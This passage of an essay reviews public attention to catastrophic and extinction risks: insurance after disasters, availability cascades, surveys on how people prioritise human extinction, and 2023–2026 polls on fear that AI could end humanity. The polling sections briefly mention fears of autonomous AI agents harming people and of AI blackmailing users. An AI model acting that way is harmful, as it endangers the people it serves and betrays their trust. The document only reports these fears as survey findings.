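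The 1994 Northridge earthquake in California caused about $20 billion in insured losses. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Fewer Quake Insurance Takers in California* (2008), 30% of the state's homeowners had earthquake cover in 1996 and about 12% in 2008, and a spokesman for the Insurance Information Institute blamed the passage of time. But forgetting may not fully explain the decline, because the insurance also changed. After Northridge, homeowners had to pay more for less protection from a new state-created insurer, the California Earthquake Authority, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Quake Coverage Has Shrunk in California*. Los Angeles Times (2017) gives further reasons, including a mistaken belief among some residents that their ordinary policies covered earthquakes.

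The California Department of Insurance's *Earthquake Premium and Policy Count Data Call* shows that 15% of homeowners' policies had earthquake cover in 2025, at an average price of $1,440 a year. If fading memories of Northridge were the whole explanation, that share should have fallen since 2008. The 2008 and 2025 figures come from different sources, but they show no sign of a continuing decline.

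### Driving instead of flying after September 2001

A disaster can also lead people to avoid one danger by exposing themselves to another. Gigerenzer (2004), in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, argued that this happened after the terrorist attacks of 2001. He uses "dread risk" for an unlikely event that kills many people at once. According to Science News' *9/11’s Fatal Road Toll*, Gigerenzer calculated that 353 more people died on US roads in the last three months of 2001 than in the same months of the previous five years, on average. If fear of flying caused these extra deaths, it killed more people than the 266 who died on the four aircraft.

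The cause of the additional road deaths is uncertain. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a published comment, argues that Gigerenzer's design could not test his hypothesis. The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from population totals. National totals can show that people flew less and that more people died on the roads, but not that the people who died would otherwise have flown. Total driving also grew at about its usual rate that autumn, so Gigerenzer's explanation holds only if people changed where or how they drove.

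After terrorists bombed trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards avoided trains, but *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* found no matching rise in fatal road accidents. This suggests that such avoidance does not inevitably lead to more road deaths. In both Spain and the United States, though, people avoided the kind of transport that terrorists had just attacked. If people brought the same instinct to a public process, they would direct money toward preventing a repeat of the last disaster, which might help or hurt efforts to prevent other tail risks, depending on how closely those risks resembled it.

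### Wiener's tragedy of the uncommons

*The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) gives the fullest version of the argument that people neglect the rarest and largest disasters. Its title refers to the "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, each have a reason to take too much. Communities can often solve that problem because they see the damage, learn from it and agree on limits. Wiener thinks rare catastrophes happen too seldom for anyone to learn from them, and the worst might leave nobody to apply the lesson.

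He gives three reasons why societies neglect such disasters. The first, "unavailability", is that people have no example to recall and so underrate the danger. The second is "mass numbing", a form of scope neglect in which concern does not rise in proportion to the number of deaths. The third is "underdeterrence", meaning that the threat of punishment does little to make people careful beforehand. Courts and voters mostly punish people after harm has occurred, but a company that caused a global catastrophe could not pay for the damage, and the courts might not survive to hear the case.

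The public often worries more than experts do about familiar, vivid dangers, but Wiener expects the reverse for the rarest catastrophes. He thinks precautions against these catastrophes are justified because people can't learn about them from experience, but he warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely.

The first reason is partly an extrapolation. Laboratory studies, including the button-pressing experiments of Hertwig and colleagues, and insurance data show that people rely on what they have seen or can remember. None of this research tested how people respond to a danger that has never occurred but that they have often heard described.

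Experiments also support numbing, including the study of oil-pond birds that Yudkowsky cites. But numbing appears to conflict with Gigerenzer's dread risk, in which people fear deaths that occur together more than the same number spread over time. Both can be true if one large disaster moves people more than many separate deaths, but a disaster that kills 200 million moves them hardly more than one that kills 2 million. People could then care a great deal about catastrophes and still fail to prioritize the largest over other large ones.

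The claim of underdeterrence rests on legal and economic argument rather than experiments, and it concerns the incentives of companies and officials more than what citizens believe. It is a poor reason to keep the public out of agenda-setting, because if nobody can punish a reckless company or government after a disaster, people have a stronger claim to influence its decisions beforehand.

### How repeated discussion makes a danger seem likelier

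Public discussion can draw attention to a danger that no one has experienced. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, describes how. An availability cascade begins when someone expresses alarm about a danger. Others who know little about it reasonably take the alarm as evidence and repeat it. Some who have doubts keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Journalists then cover the growing concern. Their coverage makes the danger easier to recall, so it seems more likely and more people speak up. Eventually almost everyone may appear to agree, although few have looked at the evidence and many know only what they have heard from one another.

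Kuran and Sunstein call the people who deliberately start this process "availability entrepreneurs". One of their main cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where residents learned in the late 1970s that their homes stood beside buried chemical waste. The government eventually moved hundreds of families. Kuran and Sunstein argue that public alarm went far beyond the scientific evidence of harm. Their account of how the alarm spread is an interpretation, because we can't observe what would have happened without the publicity. They accept that such campaigns sometimes do good, but propose giving civil servants more protection from sudden public demands.

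Kuran and Sunstein's reason for limiting public influence is therefore nearly the opposite of the one in the crowding-out objection. They fear that the public will overrate dangers it keeps hearing about, whereas Wiener expects it to underrate catastrophes it cannot remember. The public could underrate or overrate an unprecedented catastrophe, and effective advocates could move it from the first error to the second within a few months.

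Cascades can also spread complacency. In The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2012), Sunstein describes how people may neglect serious dangers when they keep telling one another that nothing can go badly wrong. He also suggests that people can come to see past warnings as false alarms. Some residents of New Orleans may have underrated Hurricane Katrina because they remembered officials exaggerating earlier storms. This is especially a problem for tail risks, because even an accurate warning about one will probably look like a false alarm for decades.

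### Fiction, warnings and smaller incidents

Very few people believe that humanity is about to end. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* cites two studies in which a slight majority did not think humanity would go extinct, and most of the others thought extinction was at least 500 years away. This fits the argument from availability but doesn't prove it, since people might have reached the same view by noticing how long humanity has survived.

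The idea of catastrophe is also familiar. IEA's *Apocalypse Next* (2024) notes that catastrophe and survival after it are prominent themes of popular fiction, and gives the television series *The Walking Dead* as an example. But such fiction may have little effect on what people expect. Millions of viewers can easily picture a world full of zombies, but hardly any expect one. Tversky and Kahneman's account requires a story to seem plausible as well as to come to mind easily, and viewers can learn from fiction to think of a danger as entertainment.

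Warnings from experts may carry more weight because experts present them as descriptions of the real world. In experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reading about existential risks from AI made people more aware of them. Sunstein thinks people are far more likely to protect themselves if someone reminds them of real cases in which things went wrong.

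Smaller incidents can remind people of several tail risks. In February 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and the blast injured more than 1,000 people. The COVID-19 pandemic gave nearly everyone an idea of what a worse pandemic might be like. But a small disaster can also limit what people prepare for. In a 1962 study quoted by Tversky and Kahneman, Robert Kates wrote that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers of flood-plain property thought worth worrying about. He attributed much of the difficulty of flood control to their inability to imagine floods unlike any that had occurred. Similarly, a citizen who remembers COVID-19 might support preparation for another pandemic of that size but give no thought to a virus that kills half the people it infects.

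Officials have similar trouble acting without a precedent. Several people Nathan and Hyams interviewed about AI and biotechnology described governance as reactive and thought it would improve only after a sizeable disaster. If they are right, leaving the agenda to governments would not remove the problem that Wiener attributes to the public.

### Supervolcanoes, asteroids and AI

The best available comparison does not show that depictions make up for the absence of real examples. If they did, people should worry more about asteroids and hostile AI, which have featured in many well-known films, than about supervolcanoes, which have featured in few. In June 2022, 150 online participants in Gaskell's *Existential Risks*, an undergraduate project at the University of York, ranked eleven existential risks by how much they worried about them. A lower average rank means more worry. The supervolcano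 averaged 7.26, the asteroid or comet 7.75, and "unaligned artificial intelligence" 7.79.

These differences are small, and the sample was young and mostly European. The wording may also have affected the result for AI. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* may not connect it with the word "unaligned", which researchers use for a system whose goals differ from what people intend. Any ranking puts some risks near the bottom, so a low position does not mean that people ignore a danger.

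The top of the list fits the availability heuristic better. Participants ranked climate change first, nuclear war second and natural pandemics third. They answered during the war in Ukraine and two years after COVID-19 began to spread. They ranked natural pandemics above engineered ones, although Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that an engineered pandemic was about 300 times more likely to cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. Recent experience of a natural pandemic would explain this, though the ranking is not necessarily a mistake, since Ord's figures are his own judgments.

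None of the three leading risks has caused human extinction, and no country has fought a full-scale nuclear war. Participants worried about them anyway, probably because they could easily find smaller examples in hot summers, the bombing of Hiroshima, and COVID-19. This suggests that a risk is more likely to escape public attention when people remember no related event than when only its worst outcome is unprecedented.

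Gaskell's result for AI is also out of date. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the survey, and public concern about AI has since grown considerably, even though there has been no AI catastrophe. People could use the technology themselves, hear experts argue about its dangers and read about smaller failures. Supervolcanoes have no such everyday reminders, so they are more likely than AI to be neglected if the public helps set the agenda.

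## How much priority do ordinary people give to preventing human extinction?

Worry about a danger is a poor guide to how much people would give up to prevent it. Gaskell's participants compared existential risks with one another, so their answers can't show whether they would put any of those risks ahead of hospitals or schools. The crowding-out objection is about that choice, and few researchers have asked the public about it.

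Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) addressed this question most directly in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, which reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. They circulated an earlier version in 2024 as *Beliefs about the end of humanity*.

### How likely extinction is, and how likely it would have to be

In July 2022, researchers asked 185 Americans how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next hundred years, and how likely extinction would have to be this century for it to become "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". In February 2023, they asked 143 people in China the same two questions, but used "this century" in both.

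| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction | 5% | 15% |
| Mean estimate | 20.1% | 22.5% |
| Median chance required for top priority | 30% | 40% |
| Mean chance required | 39.7% | 41.3% |
| Share who required a higher chance than they estimated | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| Share who said extinction would be bad | 68.6% | 69.9% |
| Share who said it would be good | 6.5% | 9.1% |

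Coleman and colleagues expected lower estimates in China, partly because people in more collectivist societies may worry less about technology. The median estimate was higher in China, but the two countries did not differ significantly on either the estimate or the threshold. With samples this small, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

The American median estimate is close to the 6% median in a survey of 80 specialists that Coleman and colleagues cite. Nearly three-quarters of the Americans put the chance of extinction at 1% or more, so most had not dismissed it as too unlikely to matter.

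The exact figures are unreliable, though. In an earlier study that Coleman and colleagues mention, only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within a hundred years. *End of world beliefs are common* reports that a third of Americans think the world will end in their lifetime, but that may include religious endings as well as extinction. When the think tank Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the chance of extinction from AI alone by 2100, the median answer was about 15%. That is three times what the Americans in Coleman's study gave for all causes together. If both groups were reporting the same settled beliefs, the estimate for AI alone could not be higher.

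The samples add to the uncertainty because people who sign up for sites that pay them to take part in research may differ from other citizens in age, education or patience with strange questions. The American participants came from one such site, Prolific, and the Chinese participants came from a similar service, Lucid, where the researchers dropped 59 of 202 recruits for failing an attention check. These differences matter less for experiments that compare randomly assigned groups from the same pool. ORI plans to run nationally representative surveys on extinction as part of *The End of the World*, a research project that started in May 2025.

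### Wanting more spending without putting extinction first

The Americans in the 2022 study thought the world spent 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and that it should spend 11% (both medians). World income was then roughly $100 trillion a year, so their estimate of current spending came to about $2 trillion, far more than the field receives on any ordinary count. Few people have an intuitive sense of percentages of world income, so the answers are better evidence that people want a large increase than that they want $11 trillion a year.

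In the same study, 62.7% agreed that reducing extinction risks should be the very highest priority. Yet 71.4% said the risk would have to be higher than their own estimate of it to be the top priority. The two groups must overlap, so at least a third of participants gave contradictory answers. It is easy for people to agree that something so grave should come first when they aren't asked to weigh it against other priorities.

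In March 2024, 251 other Americans ranked preventing human extinction against seven competing issues. Healthcare came first, with an average rank of 2.63, followed by poverty (2.84), education (3.45), homelessness (4.18) and law and order (5.05). Extinction came sixth at 5.32, ahead of transport (5.86) and car crashes (6.67). Few harms are more visible or immediate than car crashes, so a simple preference for visible harms can't explain this order.

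Participants were also more divided about extinction than the average suggests. The ranks they gave it had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 2.73, compared with about 2.29 if they had placed it at random. Many must therefore have put it near the top or near the bottom, much as bids for insurance against unlikely losses cluster at zero and at very large sums.

Other ways of asking give different results, some favouring extinction prevention and others favouring current issues. Coleman and colleagues twice used a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise a current issue such as healthcare) to +3 (strongly prioritise reducing extinction risks). Participants who had received no special instruction averaged +0.54 in January 2023 and −0.68 in March. The January group had just imagined a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, which may have raised its answers. In *The Psychology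 of Existential Risk*, 183 Americans compared funding for extinction prevention with funding for areas such as education and health care. They averaged 5.43 on a seven-point scale where anything above 4 favours extinction prevention.

The gap between the 5% estimate and the 30% threshold is compatible with wanting much more spending on preventing extinction, because the threshold is for making it the top priority. Suppose a government spends 0.1% of its budget on preventing extinction and 20% on healthcare, and its citizens would prefer 2% and 20%. Following their wishes would multiply the money for preventing extinction by twenty, even though healthcare would still get ten times as much. So little is currently spent on extinction risks that the public could rank them well below healthcare without crowding them out.

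Whether efforts to prevent catastrophic risks gained from public input would depend on the procedure. A budgeting exercise could fund the sixth item on a list, but a candidate who campaigns on three issues would probably leave it out. These participants were also judging extinction in general, and they might not support work on an obscure cause of it.

Whether a 30% threshold is too high depends on both the expected loss and how much the money can reduce it. A 5% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, or 4 million a year over a century, before counting anyone not yet born. Coleman and colleagues note that many experts would make prevention the top priority at far lower probabilities. But if a trillion dollars reduced the risk from 5% to 4.99%, it would save an expected 800,000 lives at $1.25 million each, and many health programmes could do better. In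 the 2022 study, 92.4% of the Americans believed that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. Participants in the 2024 study rated governments as the most capable of doing so and ordinary citizens as the least. But nobody asked participants in either study how much risk a given sum would remove.

### Two attempts to raise the priority

If people rank extinction below healthcare because they haven't grasped its scale, showing them the scale should change the ranking. Coleman and colleagues tested this with 1,000 Americans. Half were first asked how likely a risk would have to be to deserve top priority if it would kill everyone in a city of one million. They then answered the same question about the whole world. The other half answered only the question about the world.

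Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, and the share of people whose threshold exceeded their own estimate from 75.1% to 62.7%. But when participants then weighed preventing extinction against healthcare, education, law and order, transport and homelessness, the two groups gave almost the same answers (+0.54 and +0.64, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

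In another study, researchers gave half of 568 Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in calculating expected value. One lesson explained that safety measures were worth their cost for a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands. Among the trainees, 85.4% solved at least two of the three practice problems. The researchers then told them to apply the method to extinction.

Training in expected value did not change participants' priorities (−0.69, against −0.68 without training) or their thresholds. It did lower their estimates of the risk, from a median of 12% in the untrained group to 5%. As a result, the training increased the share of people who thought extinction too unlikely to be the top priority, from 60.9% to 77%. This should discourage organisers who hope that teaching expected value would lead a citizens' assembly to favour tail risks.

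Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. They also consider that trainees may not have known how to apply the method to extinction, or that people already reasoned roughly this way. Fifteen minutes alone at a computer is also very different from several weekends of discussion with experts.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Most people want to prevent human extinction, but this may be for the same reason they want to prevent any disaster that kills billions. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that going from 99% to 100% was a greater loss than going from peace to 99%, because only extinction would end humanity's future. He predicted that most people would disagree.

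Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested the prediction on 2,507 participants in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no deaths and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

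They tried four other versions of the question. One replaced people with zebras, and another had the catastrophe make people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, since humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but not from losing everyone. In the last, survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad.

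| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was right. Schubert, Caviola and Faber conclude that people focus on the victims and overlook the future unless something draws their attention to it. The zebra result fits this explanation if people feel less for dying zebras than for dying humans. The sterility result fits too, although the increase among Americans for that version narrowly missed statistical significance.

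However, the plain question detects only very strong concern for the future. With a world population of 8 billion, the first 80% is 6.4 billion deaths and the last 20% is 1.6 billion, so only people who think the end of humanity's future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths would give Parfit's answer. Someone who thinks it is as bad as 4 billion deaths would not, so the 77% of Britons who didn't give that answer may include many who care a great deal about the future.

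The version with a wonderful future also changes the facts. In the 183-person survey, Americans expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and people with that expectation can reasonably answer differently when told the future will be perfect. The reminder is a cleaner test because it mostly points out something participants already knew, though some may have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

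### Scope insensitivity

Psychologists often explain such answers by scope insensitivity, or scope neglect, which Yudkowsky illustrated with birds in oil ponds. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) give an example with human lives in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*. They asked 25 participants in Britain to imagine being a minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several projects to save people from floods. For projects in Britain, participants gave an average of £13,175 to save one person, £2,972 per person to save five, and about £7 per person to save 10,812. The spending limit prevented them from giving proportionally to the largest group, but it doesn't explain the drop at five people, since giving £13,175 for each of them would have totaled only about £66,000.

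Researchers still disagree about how widespread this is. Critics of surveys that ask people what they would pay for public goods had said there were few tests with independent samples, but *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a review of that research, counts over 30. *Beyond ordinal scales* describes the phenomenon as well attested but acknowledges the debate about its extent.

The thresholds for extinction look insensitive to scope. Even after thinking about the city, the median participant would give preventing extinction top priority only if its probability were at least 9.5%, which amounts to 760 million expected deaths. The certain destruction of the city would kill one million people. Someone with that threshold for extinction who set thresholds in proportion to expected deaths would not put the city first even if its destruction were certain, because the expected deaths would be 760 times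 too few.

But scope insensitivity explains the low ranking of extinction less well. The comparison with a city made the scale clearer and lowered people's thresholds, but didn't change their choices between extinction and everyday issues. Scope insensitivity can't fully explain the answers to Parfit's question either. Someone who barely distinguishes one huge death toll from another will see little difference between 80% and 100% dying, but so will someone who counts the deaths accurately. And about twice as many people found extinction uniquely bad when the question asked about zebras, with the same percentages.

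### The dangers people have in mind

People asked about "extinction" have to imagine the cause themselves. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) of Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name, without a list, the three things most likely to cause it in the next hundred years. The survey ran from 31 July to 2 August 2024. After weighting the answers to match the adult population, they estimated that 58% would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% cosmic events such as asteroids, 10% natural disasters and 9% AI.

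One in four people named asteroids or something similar unprompted, which is more than one would expect if people could think only of dangers they remember. A larger share chose AI from a list than named it unprompted. About 17% chose it in a 2023 YouGov poll, even though people in that poll seem to have picked fewer causes each. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may fear looking silly. Concern about AI has grown since then. Elsey and Moss's question also raised the subject of extinction, so it can't show how many people would have brought that up on their own.

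Surveys about AI also give some idea of what people mean when they say other things matter more. In May 2023 many AI researchers and executives signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Rethink Priorities polled US adults about the statement on 2 and 3 June. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023) reports that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

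Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports on a follow-up survey that year, which asked a new sample for their reasons. Among the 342 people who disagreed, the most common reason was that other priorities were more important (36%). Another 23.4% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said it was not a threat yet. The sample was unweighted, and people can't always report their real reasons.

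Many of the people who cited "other priorities" were objecting to the statement's comparison, saying that AI was nowhere near as serious as nuclear war or pandemics, and others named climate change. They were often putting one possible catastrophe ahead of another, so their input might move money among tail risks without crowding those risks out in favor of everyday problems. Younger people cited other priorities more often than older people (43.3% against 27.8%).

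### A mistake or a different set of values

Some writers think the public's answers are mistaken. Yudkowsky thinks that the subject of extinction puts people into a "different mode of thinking", where someone who would never hurt a child can say that humanity may not deserve to survive. Few people in these surveys went that far, though about a quarter of Americans called extinction neither good nor bad. The effect of a short reminder is better evidence that people's answers are mistaken. Participants who did better on a test that required them to resist a tempting wrong answer were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, although this correlation doesn't show that more thought would change other people's minds. Schubert, in a post about *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, suggests that views on extinction may be unusually unstable because the question is hard and most people have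 hardly considered it.

The other reading is that people understand the question and care most about those who are already alive or who will live whatever happens. Longtermists, by contrast, usually count the happy people who would never be born as part of the loss from extinction. When asked whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better, the 183 Americans averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale, just above the midpoint. Philosophers disagree about this too, so the public's view isn't clearly a mistake.

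People seem to care about more than those now living. In Coleman, Caviola and colleagues' *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, participants preferred a humanity that lasted 300,000 years, with a million people alive at a time, to a shorter-lived alternative. Many people apparently want the species to continue for its own sake, but not at the expense of everything else.

People can also estimate a high risk of extinction and give preventing it low priority without being confused. In the economic model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the prospect of extinction always makes people more impatient, because it is better to consume before the end than to save for a future that may not come. That would weaken the case for any long-term investment, including in survival. This result is theoretical, and it fits poorly with people who say they want far more spent on prevention.

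Both readings are partly right. The reminder raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States, so perhaps a quarter of people had overlooked a point they found decisive once they noticed it. Half of the Britons and three-fifths of the Americans still disagreed with Parfit afterwards. A long discussion might persuade more of them, but there is no good reason to assume it would.

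People committed to reducing existential risk gave Parfit's answer 86% of the time without a reminder. They may have thought harder about the question, or the field may attract people who already agree with him. Cremer and Kemp propose studying how humanity might end separately from the ethical question of whether its end would be uniquely bad, which would at least show which disagreements are about facts. This would not settle whether the public's values should bind the experts.

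In practice, the moral disagreement may affect fewer decisions than it seems to. A nuclear war or an engineered virus that could kill everyone could more easily kill 80%, so someone who cares only about the deaths still has ample reason to prevent either. The two views lead to different priorities for measures that matter only for recovery. A sealed refuge that kept 10,000 people alive through a global plague would save very few lives compared with the number lost, but for anyone who agrees with Parfit, it might be the most valuable thing humanity ever built.

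## How many people fear that AI could end humanity, and what rules do they support?

Pollsters have asked Americans repeatedly about one particular cause of extinction, AI, and by autumn 2026 most said it worried them.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of US adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The poll surveyed 1,202 people, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026). Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

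Two weeks earlier, the London firm Public First had polled 2,064 US adults for the news outlet Politico on the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

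The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked about the pace of AI development instead, and published the results on 8 October. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, and Elon Musk had already called publicly for slower development of advanced AI, while President Trump dismissed talk of existential risk. About half of respondents in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

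There is little evidence that the warnings caused the alarm. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from March. *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026) reports a YouGov survey from May, four months before AP-NORC's result of 64%. The two pollsters worded their questions differently, so the lower figure doesn't mean that concern fell over the summer. Neither question was about extinction, so the warnings may still have raised that fear in particular.

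### The trend since 2023

On 3 April 2023, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question in November, the total was 43%. By the end of 2024 it was 36%, according to a survey of 1,110 adults reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*.

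AI systems improved greatly in those twenty months, so people's concern evidently didn't depend on the technology alone. The first survey came shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in some AI development. Concern may have faded along with the publicity, much as people drop flood insurance in the years after a flood.

Concern has since risen again, but mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the share of liberals who were concerned at 42% in 2023 and 61% in 2026. The share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, so the two groups are now 17 points apart. People may be taking cues from politicians they already support, since Trump has opposed a slowdown, but these figures can't test that explanation.

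The size of the political gap also depends on how serious a risk respondents must see to be counted. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. In the 18–21 September poll behind YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". Majorities on both sides see some danger, and they disagree mainly about how serious it is.

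General unease about AI, by contrast, rose and then levelled off. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It has barely moved since, and was again 52% in June 2026. Even so, McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that young adults' concern had continued to rise and that many worried about jobs. A reader would conclude from the Pew series alone that opinion settled in 2023, but from the YouGov series alone that it fell and then split by ideology.

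### Outside the United States

British and American opinion look similar on the questions that pollsters have asked in both countries. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews surveys from October 2023 in which 48% of Britons and 49% of Americans thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, while 38% of Britons and 34% of Americans thought the benefits outweighed the risks. In another survey that autumn, 60% of Britons thought their government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 3% thought it was doing too much. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after the warnings of September 2026.

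Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% of Americans say AI's current effect on society is negative and 10% say it is positive, while most see a mixture. In Ipsos' 2026 survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

Human extinction would affect every country, so an assembly representing everyone at risk would draw most of its members from outside Europe and North America. This evidence suggests it would start out more hopeful about AI than an American assembly. But people can be excited about AI products and still fear what later systems might do, and the Ipsos results don't show how people in the more hopeful regions would judge the risk of extinction.

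### How wording changes the numbers

In August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans in a YouGov survey thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Three months later, only 43% of adults told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The gap of more than 30 points is probably more because of the wording than because the first survey covered registered voters rather than all adults. People who think the chance is above zero can agree that AI "could someday" pose a threat, but they have to feel some worry now to call themselves concerned.

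Even fewer people say AI is likely to end humanity. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| What people agreed with | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI could someday threaten humanity's existence | Registered voters, August 2023 | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
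| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Adults, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Adults, September 2026 | 63% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | Registered voters, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Almost certain that AI will destroy humanity | Adults, September 2026 | 17% |

A campaigner could truthfully cite the second row as evidence of overwhelming public fear, and an opponent could cite the fourth as evidence that most voters don't expect the worst.

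"Concerned" is also ambiguous. A person may be very concerned about extinction because they think it fairly probable, or because they think it improbable but so terrible that any chance of it is worrying. A second YouGov survey, of 1,000 US citizens on 7–11 April 2023, helps to separate these by asking about both concern and likelihood for nine possible causes of extinction. For AI, 46% were at least somewhat concerned and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. For an "act of God", 42% were at least somewhat concerned but 62% thought it at least somewhat likely, presumably because some believers expect such an end without dreading it.

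The researchers designed the second survey partly to answer critics of the first, which had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction. This time they first asked about the end of humanity in general, let people answer that extinction from AI was impossible (10% did), and raised the idea of a pause only afterwards. Concern was again 46%, so the earlier result was not simply a product of alarming questions beforehand.

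But naming a cause seems to raise concern. Before the survey mentioned any specific danger, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the human race ending, compared with 46% for AI and 66% for nuclear weapons, although extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from one of them. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a detailed event more probable than a broader one that includes it.

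A pollster can also get a substantial minority to express casual concern about almost any catastrophe by naming it. In the same survey, 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion wiping out humanity, and 10% were concerned about all nine causes. Some of the concern about AI is probably equally casual, but subtracting 25 points from every result would be wrong, because people who worry about aliens may sincerely worry about AI too.

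Fewer people select a given cause of extinction when they have to choose among several. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 citizens picked up to three most likely causes from a list, and 55% included nuclear war. In 2023, when people judged each cause separately, 70% called extinction from nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely. Without a list, even fewer people name a danger they seldom think of. Only 9% of Britons named AI when Elsey and Moss surveyed them this way in 2024.

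Campaign groups' polls often also push answers towards alarm by asking yes-or-no questions and by grouping different dangers together. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance" to develop weapons of mass destruction or blackmail users. Of the 2,000 adults, 63% answered yes, 17% no and 20% were unsure. People with no firm opinion tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias, and a yes-or-no format does nothing to limit this. The 63% may also include people who fear blackmail but not weapons.

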